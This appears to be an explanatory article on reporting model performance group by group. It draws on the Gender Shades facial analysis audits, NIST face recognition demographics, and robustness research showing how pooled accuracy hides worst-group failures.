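# Reporting model performance group by group: what robustness evaluation can take from fairness auditing

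## What pooled and disaggregated evaluation are

Machine learning researchers usually test a model by running it on examples whose answers they already know and counting its mistakes. Most often they publish a pooled metric, which is a single score for the whole test set, such as an accuracy of 94%. Disaggregated evaluation uses the same predictions but counts the mistakes separately for each group of people or each source of data. It might report one accuracy for men and one for women, or one for each hospital.

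Other industries also break results down by group. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age. In medical imaging, *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes breakdowns by patient group and by recording equipment as becoming the accepted norm.

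### The arithmetic of a pooled score

Barocas and colleagues give a simple case of a test set with 100 examples, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about every example from group A and wrong about every example from group B still has a pooled accuracy of 90%.

The general rule behind the example is that a pooled error rate is a weighted average. As long as each example belongs to exactly one group,

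pooled error = sum over groups of (share of the test set × error in the group)

If a group supplies *n* of the *N* test examples and the model errs on a fraction *e* of them, it makes *n* × *e* mistakes on that group. The pooled error rate is the total number of mistakes across all groups divided by *N*, so each group's error rate is weighted by *n*/*N*, its share of the test set.

Because no error rate can exceed 100%, a group can add no more to the pooled error than its share of the test set, so a group with a 5% share can add at most 5 points. Suppose the model errs on 4% of everyone else. If it is always wrong on the small group, the pooled error is 3.8 + 5 = 8.8%, which is an accuracy of 91.2%. If it errs on 40% of the small group, ten times the rate for everyone else, the pooled error is 5.8%, less than two points above what it would be if the model did as well on the small group as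 on the rest. Conversely, a pooled error of 3% is compatible with an error of up to 60% in a group with a 5% share.

The shares are a property of the test set, not the model. If a model has an error of 2% at one hospital and 20% at another, its pooled error is 3.8% on a test set with nine patients from the first hospital for every one from the second, and 11% on an even split. Two teams could correctly report these two figures for the same model.

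One way to avoid this is to choose the weights deliberately. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), a paper on training methods, presents the ordinary average alongside two alternatives. Group-balanced accuracy gives every group the same weight regardless of size, and worst-group accuracy gives all the weight to the group with the lowest score. For the system with groups A and B, the ordinary average is 90%, group-balanced accuracy is 50% and worst-group accuracy is 0%.

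The weighted-average rule holds for metrics, such as accuracy, that are the mean of a separate score for each example. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call these metrics decomposable in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. The rule does not hold for the area under the ROC curve, a common metric in medicine, which measures how often the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Some of those pairs take the positive case from one group and the negative case from another. No group's own score includes these pairs, so the pooled figure cannot be calculated by weighting the group scores.

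### Groups, domains and gaps

A group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as everyone over 65. People who share two or more characteristics, such as women over 65, form an intersectional group. Intersectional groups need their own scores because a score for women, for example, is still an average over women of all ages. A system can do tolerably well on women and on older people but fail older women. The well-known Gender Shades audit of facial analysis software found a pattern of this sort.

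A domain is a source or setting of data, such as one hospital, camera, region or website. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. For a kitchen robot trained in one home, new data from that home are in-distribution, and data from the home next door are OOD.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much a change of domain can affect a classifier's error rate. They used photographs from camera traps, which are motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at 20 locations in the American Southwest. A classifier trained to identify animals at ten of the locations misclassified 19% of new photographs from those locations and 41% of photographs from nine locations it had never seen. The species and region were the same,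 and the overall mix of species was similar, so the new backgrounds and lighting are the likelier causes of the increase.

The same paper gives an example of a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that helps on the training source but fails elsewhere. A commercial image tagger identified a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. Grass is good evidence for cows in most photographs, so a model that relies on it will score well until it is tested on cows in other settings.

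A performance gap is the difference in a metric between two groups or domains. If a voice assistant mishears 5% of one person's requests and 20% of another's, the gap is 15 points. Gaps of that size occur in current medical systems too. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) studied the detection of enlarged hearts using 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups that could be formed from the images' records, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across subgroups that an algorithm found by searching the data.

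Worst-group performance is a model's score on the group or domain where it does worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset to show how far this score can fall below the average. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water and land, mostly matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard model reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. Because pooled error weights each group by its size, a group as rare as those 56 images can add at most about 1.2 points to it.

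That dataset is artificial, but the same experiment on photographs of celebrities gave a larger gap. The model had to tell blond hair from dark, and its accuracy was 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. It was almost perfect on the training images for every group, so the gap was not visible in its training scores.

### Two fields that split the score

Research on algorithmic fairness, the study of how systems treat different people, grew sharply after 2016. That year, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, software US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The software's maker disputed the analysis. Disaggregated evaluation became one of the field's main methods, and Barocas and colleagues list some of its findings. Five commercial speech recognition systems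 made far more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, and six object classifiers did worse on household objects photographed in poorer countries and households. Researchers in this field commonly take such differences as evidence of unfairness, though Pfohl and colleagues argue that this inference is unreliable when the groups' underlying data differ. The field also studies harms other than unequal error rates, since a system can be equally accurate for everyone and still produce demeaning stereotypes.

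Research on robustness to natural distribution shift tests whether a model still works when the data come from elsewhere, such as a different hospital, a different camera or a later year. "Natural" excludes changes that researchers make by hand, such as adding noise to an image. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) present the best-known collection of such cases in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets ranging from tissue slides to product reviews. They treat all data as a mixture of domains and distinguish two ways the mixture can change. In domain generalization, the test domains are entirely new, and researchers typically score the model by its average performance. In subpopulation shift, the domains are familiar but their proportions change, and researchers usually score the model by its performance on the worst domain.

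The tissue slides are a case of domain generalization. A tumour-detection model was 93.2% accurate on slides from the hospitals it had learned from and 70.3% accurate on slides from a new one. For subpopulation shift, the benchmark includes a dataset of online comments. The model has to identify toxic comments, and the domains are the demographic groups that the comments mention. Accuracy was 92.2% on average and 56.0% in the worst case. Koh and colleagues picked their datasets because scores dropped on them, and they describe others on which scores changed little, so the figures indicate how large a drop can be but not how often drops occur.

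The comments dataset would also fit in a fairness paper, since the two fields overlap. Some researchers define fairness as good performance on the worst-off group, which is effectively a robustness criterion. For years, though, much robustness research relied on pooled OOD scores, which was a reasonable choice.

### Accuracy on the line

The reason was an empirical regularity. Theory guaranteed only that the difference between a model's accuracy on two data sources cannot exceed a certain measure of the distance between the sources, which rules out almost nothing when the distance is large. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained many models on the same source, varying the architecture, the amount of training data, the random seed and so on. They scored every model on two test sets, one in-distribution and one OOD, and plotted each model as a dot, with in-distribution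 accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The whole project used more than 3,000 models.

On many pairs of datasets, the dots fell very close to a straight line, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a line accounted for 99.5% of the variation in scores on a later reproduction of the collection. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4%. These fits use the probit scale, on which going from 50% to 84% accuracy counts as much as going from 84% to 98%. Models lost accuracy on the new data, often a lot, but by a predictable amount. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along the same line.

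This was reassuring because, if the pattern holds, a hospital that wants the best model for unfamiliar patients can take the one that does best on familiar patients. Miller and colleagues also found that the pattern tended to hold across a family of related shifts, so a good result on one OOD test set seemed informative about the others.

A model that relies on a spurious correlation, such as identifying cows by looking for grass, gains accuracy on data like its training data but loses accuracy on other data. If many models did this, the most accurate models on familiar data would be among the least accurate elsewhere, and the dots would slope downwards. The dots sloped upwards, and *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers often took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations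 are rare in practice.

Miller and colleagues were more careful than some of their readers, calling the practical implications conditional and publishing the exceptions. The starkest exception was the tumour data, where models with about 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital. In most of the plots, each dot's OOD accuracy was a pooled score, and pooling can produce the line.

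### The steps of a disaggregated evaluation

Most of the work in splitting a score by group is deciding how to split it and interpreting the result. The calculation is trivial once a team has made those decisions and has the data. The steps below are in their natural order, though a team that discovers it has only a dozen examples of some group will have to go back a step or two.

1. Decide what the evaluation is for. Equal treatment of groups and reliable performance everywhere are different aims, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.
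2. Choose the groups and domains to report, intersectional groups included.
3. Build the test set and measure each group, with an estimate of the uncertainty. A group with a 5% share of 1,000 examples is 50 people.
4. Work out what a difference between groups means. The model may be at fault, or the task may be harder in one place: Koh and colleagues point out that wheat heads are more difficult to detect in images where the plants grow close together.
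5. Check whether the group results hold at a new site or a later date. In the satellite data from WILDS, the gap between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years than the training images.
6. Publish the scores together with the choices behind them, so that people outside the team can interpret both.

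## The facial analysis audits of 2018 and 2019

An algorithmic audit is a structured test of a deployed system, often by outsiders who intend to publish the results. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit of facial analysis software, tested three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph of their face. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

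Researchers were already reporting the accuracy of facial software by group before 2018. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) dates the practice in face recognition to at least 2002. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which Klare and colleagues found that face recognition systems of the kind US police use were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. They also cite a 2015 report on gender classifiers from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests facial software. Its nine classifiers were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women's faces than on men's. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so the report could show little about Black women.

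Buolamwini and Gebru added two things. They reported intersectional groups, and they named the companies.

### How the audit worked

Gender Shades first checked whether an existing test set was suitable. It considered IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures whose makers had aimed for geographic diversity, and Adience, a gender classification benchmark with 2,194 usable subjects. One author labelled each person's skin type from a photograph and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, or 22 people.

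The pair therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Parliamentarians are public figures, and their governments post their portraits online under permissive licences. The six parliaments also ranked high worldwide for their share of women, and the African and Nordic populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of human skin colour.

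Buolamwini and Gebru labelled the portraits by skin type instead of race because skin varies widely among people of the same race and racial categories differ between countries. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skain into six types when judging the risk of skin cancer. Three annotators labelled every portrait, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker", partly so that a label off by one type would usually still put a person in the right group. The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can describe people perceived as White.

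The annotators labeled gender based on names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance. They used only two categories because the products returned only two, and the authors acknowledge that this leaves out transgender identities.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. All three companies sold their classifiers to developers to build into products. None reported its classifier's accuracy on an existing gender benchmark in its documentation, so customers had neither a pooled score nor a score for each group.

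### The error rates

The table gives each group's share of the test set and the percentage of that group that each product misclassified.

| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
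| All women | 44.6% | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All men | 55.4% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| All darker-skinned people | 46.4% | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| All lighter-skinned people | 53.6% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value". That term normally means the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right, but the figures they report under that name behave arithmetically as the share of each group that the product classified correctly.

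Splitting the results by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have hidden the highest error rates. Microsoft's 10.7% error rate on women averages 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. Face++ had its lowest error rate, 0.7%, on darker-skinned men, although its rate was 16.5% on darker-skinned people overall and 4.7% on lighter-skinned people. Nearly all of the 16.5% came from women, so a reader who saw only the split by skin type would wrongly conclude that Face++ did badly on dark skin in general.

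Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set and between 61.0% and 72.4% of each product's mistakes.

### The same classifier on other test sets

Weighting each group's error by its share of the test set should reproduce the table's bottom line. For Microsoft it does:

0.213 × 20.8 + 0.250 × 6.0 + 0.233 × 1.7 + 0.303 × 0.0 = 6.3%

IBM's rows also give the published 12.1%. The rows for Face++ give 9.2%, slightly below the published 10.0%.

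The same sum gives Microsoft's pooled error for a different mix of people, assuming the classifier's four error rates stay the same. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the shares below in the two older benchmarks.

| Mix of people | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Microsoft's pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Parliaments | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% | 6.3% |
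| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% | 2.7% |
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% | 2.2% |

With IJB-A's mix, the error falls by almost two thirds, although the classifier is the same and still misclassifies one darker-skinned woman in five. The calculation isolates the effect of the mix and does not predict what Microsoft would have scored on the actual benchmarks. Error rates there would probably have been higher for everyone, because photographs in IJB-A and Adience vary much more in pose, lighting and expression than official portraits do.

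The mix also affects how much fixing the problem lowers the pooled error. If Microsoft had eliminated every error on darker-skinned women, its pooled error would have dropped by 4.4 percentage points on the Pilot Parliaments mix and by 0.9 points on the IJB-A mix. An engineering team that watched only a pooled score on the IJB-A mix would have had little reason to work on those errors.

Readers can estimate an overall error rate for their own users by averaging the four groups' error rates, weighted by each group's share of those users. This assumes that the error rates hold for those users' photographs.

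### The South Africa check

The assumption about photographs could also have undermined the audit itself. In the test set, 570 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments, and 590 of the 681 lighter-skinned people sat in Nordic ones. Comparing darker with lighter skin was therefore nearly the same as comparing African with Nordic portraits. The Nordic portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. If the classifiers did worse only because some photographs were poorer, the apparent difference between groups of people would be a difference between domains, with each parliament's website as a domain.

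To separate the two explanations, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on one country's portraits. South Africa suited this test because its parliament had the widest spread of skin types, with 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned members. Its portraits also had similar resolution to the Nordic ones and the most consistent pose and lighting of all six countries. If photo quality explained the gap, the gap should have shrunk or vanished in this group.

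Among the South African parliamentarians, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women and IBM 33.1%, close to their error rates for darker-skinned women on the full test set, and neither exceeded 5.7% on any other South African group. Only 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so zero errors on them is weak evidence of a very low error rate, but the error rates for the 154 darker-skinned women are so high that sample size is not a serious concern.

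The published rates also allow a comparison of the same group inside and outside South Africa. They imply that Microsoft's product misclassified about 17% of the darker-skinned women from outside South Africa and 23.8% of those from South Africa. IBM's error rate was instead higher outside South Africa, at about 37% compared with 33.1%. These differences are several points and in no consistent direction, while the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women in South Africa was more than 20 points for every product.

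Comparing groups within a single domain is simple and works for any evaluation in which groups and domains overlap, provided at least one domain contains enough examples from every group. For example, a hospital network whose older patients mostly attend one site can compare age groups within that site. The technique is similar to controlled evaluation, which reweights the data so that groups match on some variable, but it is rougher.

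The check shows that the countries' photographs alone don't explain the gap between the groups. It doesn't show why the classifiers made more errors on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that dark skin might be correlated with facial shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

Later work supports their caution. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) digitally changed only the skin type in photographs and found that the classifiers' answers were stable. They concluded that skin type by itself did not drive the unequal accuracy. They also ruled out hair length by cropping out the hair, but found that lip and eye make-up strongly predicted a "female" label. Most of the team worked at IBM, which had an obvious interest in the question, but the finding is still unfavourable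 to the technology because a classifier that relies on make-up has learned a stereotype, which is close to a spurious correlation.

The distinction affects how to fix the system. Better exposure or artificially darkened training images might help if skin colour were the cause, but if the cause is that the classifier was trained on too few African women's faces, it probably needs more varied training data.

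### The re-audit

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the three companies in December 2017 with the companies' names removed, then published them with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to see whether anything had changed, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

All three companies had released new versions. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and pooled error by 5.72 to 8.3 points. The paper reports these reductions with a percent sign, but they are differences in percentage points. IBM's error on darker-skinned women, for example, fell from 34.7% to 16.97%, a drop of 17.7 points, or about half the original error. The gap between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

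Most of the reduction in pooled error came from the group that started with the highest error rate. For Face++, that group made up 21.3% of the sample and its error rate fell by 30.4 percentage points, which accounted for 6.5 points of the 8.3-point drop in pooled error.

Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.50%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. These results were similar to those of the companies named in the first audit a year earlier.

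When IBM ran a similar test on its new version, it reported an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women, while the re-audit found 16.97%. IBM counted only predictions made with at least 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every prediction. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, ranging down to about 0.75, so a rule that discards uncertain predictions is likely to discard more of this group's difficult cases than any other group's. An evaluation that lets a model abstain should report how often it abstains for each group.

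### What the companies fixed

The named companies improved within months, chiefly on the group that the audit had singled out, while two comparable companies, Amazon and Kairos, lagged behind. This suggests that publishing the results worked. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Two companies are also a small control group.

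Two later results strengthen the case. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon, which the 2019 paper had named, on new photographs in October 2019 and found that its gender classifier did almost equally well on all four groups. Amazon's results had resembled those of the unnamed companies in 2018, but about a year later they resembled those of the named ones. Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, still had a gap of 19.1 points.

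The second is a classifier that Qiu and colleagues trained, using a modern network and 466,256 images from eight public datasets. It was 96.25% accurate on held-out images from the same datasets, but only 80.4% accurate on the darker-skinned women in the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Its 19.6% error rate for these women was about the same as Microsoft's in 2017. Technical progress alone did not close the gap in this case, which suggests that the companies had taken deliberate steps to reduce theirs.

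A more sceptical reading is that companies improve their results only on tests where they have been named. In the narrowest version, they tuned their products to the parliamentarians' portraits. Raji and Buolamwini's team had not shared the benchmark by August 2018, but the portraits were on public websites and the first paper gave enough detail for anyone to rebuild the benchmark. Qiu and colleagues, who found both Microsoft and Amazon doing well on it in 2021, suspected that it had effectively become training data.

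They also tested both products on police mugshots, which the audits had given neither company a reason to prepare for. Microsoft's product misclassified 3.7% of the images of African-American women, and Amazon's misclassified 7.1%. These were still each product's worst results, but they were far below the error rates of 20.8% and 31.37% on darker-skinned women in the audits. The comparison is loose because the photographs and labels differ, but improvements of that size are hard to explain by memorised portraits.

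A broader form of the sceptical reading, that companies fixed the audited task and little else, holds up better. To test it, Raji and colleagues collected 20 photographs of each of 80 celebrities, with 20 celebrities from each of the four groups. They ran the photographs through five functions of the Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai products. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

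| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender classification | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Age estimation | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Smile detection | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Face detection | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Microsoft's gap of 0.25 points on gender amounts to one photograph out of 400. On age, where the researchers accepted any answer within eight years, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points, and both were again least accurate on darker-skinned women. Clarifai, which nobody had audited before, had a smaller age gap than either. On smile detection, all three products were least accurate on lighter-skinned men, so the worst-off group depended on the task.

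Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks audited. The evidence is consistent with this, with two reservations. First, nobody had measured the age gaps before 2018, so they may have been even larger then. Second, the celebrity photographs came from a public dataset that developers also use for training, as Qiu and colleagues did, so the gender scores may be inflated.

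Public naming probably did lead to a real repair of gender classification, which carried over to new photographs of new people but not to a related function of the same product. The choice of task therefore matters about as much as the choice of groups when planning an evaluation. Gender classification may not have been the function most worth repairing. Raji and colleagues point out that it can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its error rates are equal.

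### Face recognition

These audits tested gender classifiers, though press coverage often presented them as tests of face recognition. A gender classifier assigns a category to a single photograph, while a face recognition system compares two. The recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and calculates a score for how similar the lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person.

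A face matching system can produce a false positive, which is a match between two different people, or a false negative, which is a failure to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold, the similarity score required for a match, reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Nearly all systems use one threshold for everyone, so if different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores with each other, that group will have more false positives.

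Good results on gender classification don't guarantee good results on face matching, or vice versa. Qiu and colleagues compared the two and found that a pair of photographs of different people was less likely to produce a false match if a gender classifier had mislabeled one of them. But people whose photographs received a mixture of right and wrong gender labels had more false negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person.

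NIST ran the largest test of recognition by group partly because of this confusion. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, noted that people widely cited the gender classification studies as evidence against recognition systems, which those studies had not tested. NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from mugshots, visa photographs, immigration applications and border crossings.

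False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. They were also higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for middle-aged adults. A number of algorithms from Chinese developers instead had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data is a cause. There were exceptions to this pattern, including some very accurate search algorithms for which Grother and colleagues could detect no difference in false positives.

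False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the domain mattered as much as the group. On mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to give good images of all races, Black and white Americans had the lowest rates. On border photographs, which are taken in a hurry and often badly lit, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. A team that tested only on mugshots would have missed these higher rates. A group-by-group table from one domain can therefore mislead, much as a pooled score can.

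The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Better cameras and lighting should reduce false negatives, but *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's running summary of results, attributes false positives mainly to the similarity of the faces themselves, so they occur even in high-quality photographs. For each algorithm that compares one photograph with another, NIST sets the threshold so that the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. It then publishes the best and worst rates among 50 groups (five regions, five age bands and two sexes) and the ratio between those two rates.

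Rates for individual groups can differ widely from the overall rate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives the example of an algorithm with that nominal rate. The algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

Small false match rates matter when a system searches a database, because each person enrolled is another chance of a false match. NIST gives the example of a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 between women, 1 in 10 million between men, and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database then produces an average of 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.2 false matches, so roughly one search in five will produce one. For a man who is not in the database, the average is 80,000 ÷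 10,000,000 = 0.008, or fewer than one search in a hundred. Searches for women therefore produce 25 times as many false matches per search, even though women are a minority of the database.

The makeup of the database also affects group scores. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm's false positive rate is about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. But the test database contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European women, and a rough correction for that lowers the ratio to about 60. With another algorithm on the same database, no group's false positive rate is more than three times the rate for East European women.

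According to NIST, the leading algorithms are very accurate, but most still distribute their errors unevenly across demographic groups, though some developers have reduced the differences since 2019. NIST advises operators to set the threshold by the group with the most false positives, which is a worst-group rule. In September 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that different developers now lead NIST's accuracy rankings for one-to-one comparison and that the gaps between demographic groups persist.

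## What robustness research later found behind pooled accuracy

While the facial analysis audits compared each product's accuracy across groups of people, robustness researchers mostly compared models. Their main evidence that the best model on familiar data is also the best choice for unfamiliar data was "accuracy on the line", a strong correlation between models' accuracy on the two kinds of data. When they split the pooled scores behind this correlation, they found large sets of unfamiliar examples on which the models that were better on familiar data did worse.

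### The claim in exact form

The line that Miller and colleagues fitted to each pair of data sources has this form:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + *b*

The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a plot of raw accuracies tends to bend near the top. The transform stretches that end of the scale and straightens the plot. For example, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0, a model with 84% in-distribution accuracy should score about 76% OOD, and one with 97.7% should score about 92%.

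The fit varied between datasets. For camera-trap photographs from new locations, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, and 54% among models trained from scratch.

Miller and colleagues also proved that the linear relationship holds in a simple artificial case. The data form two bell-shaped clouds, one for each label, and the OOD data differ in the distance between the clouds, their width, and an added shift in a random direction. Every linear classifier then falls close to one line on the probit scale, and the more features the data have, the closer it falls. The proof requires the random shift to be independent of the classifiers. If someone who knows the classifiers picks the direction, the relationship can be highly non-linear.

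Two other findings encouraged researchers to conclude that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared specialised methods for handling new domains with ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data. Across seven datasets, carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of the specialised methods. If shortcuts such as looking for grass did much damage, methods designed to avoid them should have done better. Then a large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found several patterns besides the rising line, but no case in which more accurate models were less robust.

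### Pooling over models

The choice of models can hide a falling trend. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to the tumour slides, where Miller and colleagues had found wide scatter and no linear trend. They took ten networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. They retrained only the final layer of each network for one to ten passes through the data, and repeated this ten times to produce 1,000 classifiers.

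Within a network, more passes tended to raise accuracy slightly at the familiar hospitals and lower it at the new one. The pattern was faint in some of the ten networks because their accuracy at the familiar hospitals hardly varied. It became obvious when the team added classifiers from a method that trains 24 copies at once and penalises them for relying on the same features.

Teney and colleagues then redrew their plot in the usual way, pooling all ten networks and including only the classifiers trained for ten passes. The falling trend disappeared, leaving a vertical streak of classifiers with similar accuracy at the familiar hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one, much like the pattern Wenzel's team had reported.

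They found falling trends, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets, including the artificial waterbird photographs. They also found older cases in the literature. Kaplun and colleagues, for instance, had identified a subset of the CIFAR photographs on which classifiers did worse as their in-distribution accuracy rose. When the trend is falling, a team that picks its models by in-distribution accuracy, as many benchmarks recommend, will discard the models that do best out of distribution.

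### Pooling over examples

Pooling over test examples can also hide a falling trend, and this case is closer to what the fairness audits studied. Suppose a hospital replaces an older model with a newer one, and the patients at a second hospital fall into two groups.

| Test data | Share of OOD data | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | – | 80% | 90% |
| OOD, larger group | 60% | 60% | 80% |
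| OOD, smaller group | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| OOD, pooled | 100% | 64% | 72% |

Pooled accuracy is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 70 = 64% for the older model and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72% for the newer one. On a plot of pooled scores, the newer model sits above and to the right of the older one, as accuracy on the line predicts. But for the smaller group, which makes up 40% of patients, accuracy falls from 70% to 60% with the newer model.

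The pooled score rises when one group's gain, weighted by its share of the data, exceeds the other group's weighted loss. If one group gains 20 points and the other loses 10, the pooled score rises as long as the losing group makes up less than two thirds of the data.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for groups like the smaller one in real benchmarks. Nobody had labelled such groups in advance, so they built a search method called OODSelect.

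1. Train many models on the same source and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models per task, varying the architecture, the starting weights and the training settings.
2. Run every model on every OOD example and record a 1 if it is right and a 0 if it is wrong. The result is a large table with a row for each model and a column for each example.
3. Fix a subset size, such as 1,000 examples. Search for the 1,000 columns on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their in-distribution accuracy.
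4. Repeat with other sizes. The team recommends reporting the largest subset on which the correlation is −0.3 or lower.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to lower the correlation, with a penalty if they don't add up to the chosen size. This usually finds a good subset, though not necessarily the best one.

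The table shows the largest subset for each task. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the models follow a straight line, from 1 for a perfect rising line to −1 for a perfect falling one. The Spearman correlation uses only the models' rank order, so a few unusual models cannot produce a strong correlation by themselves.

| OOD test data | Examples | Correlation, all examples | Largest subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
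|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday photographs (VLCS) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
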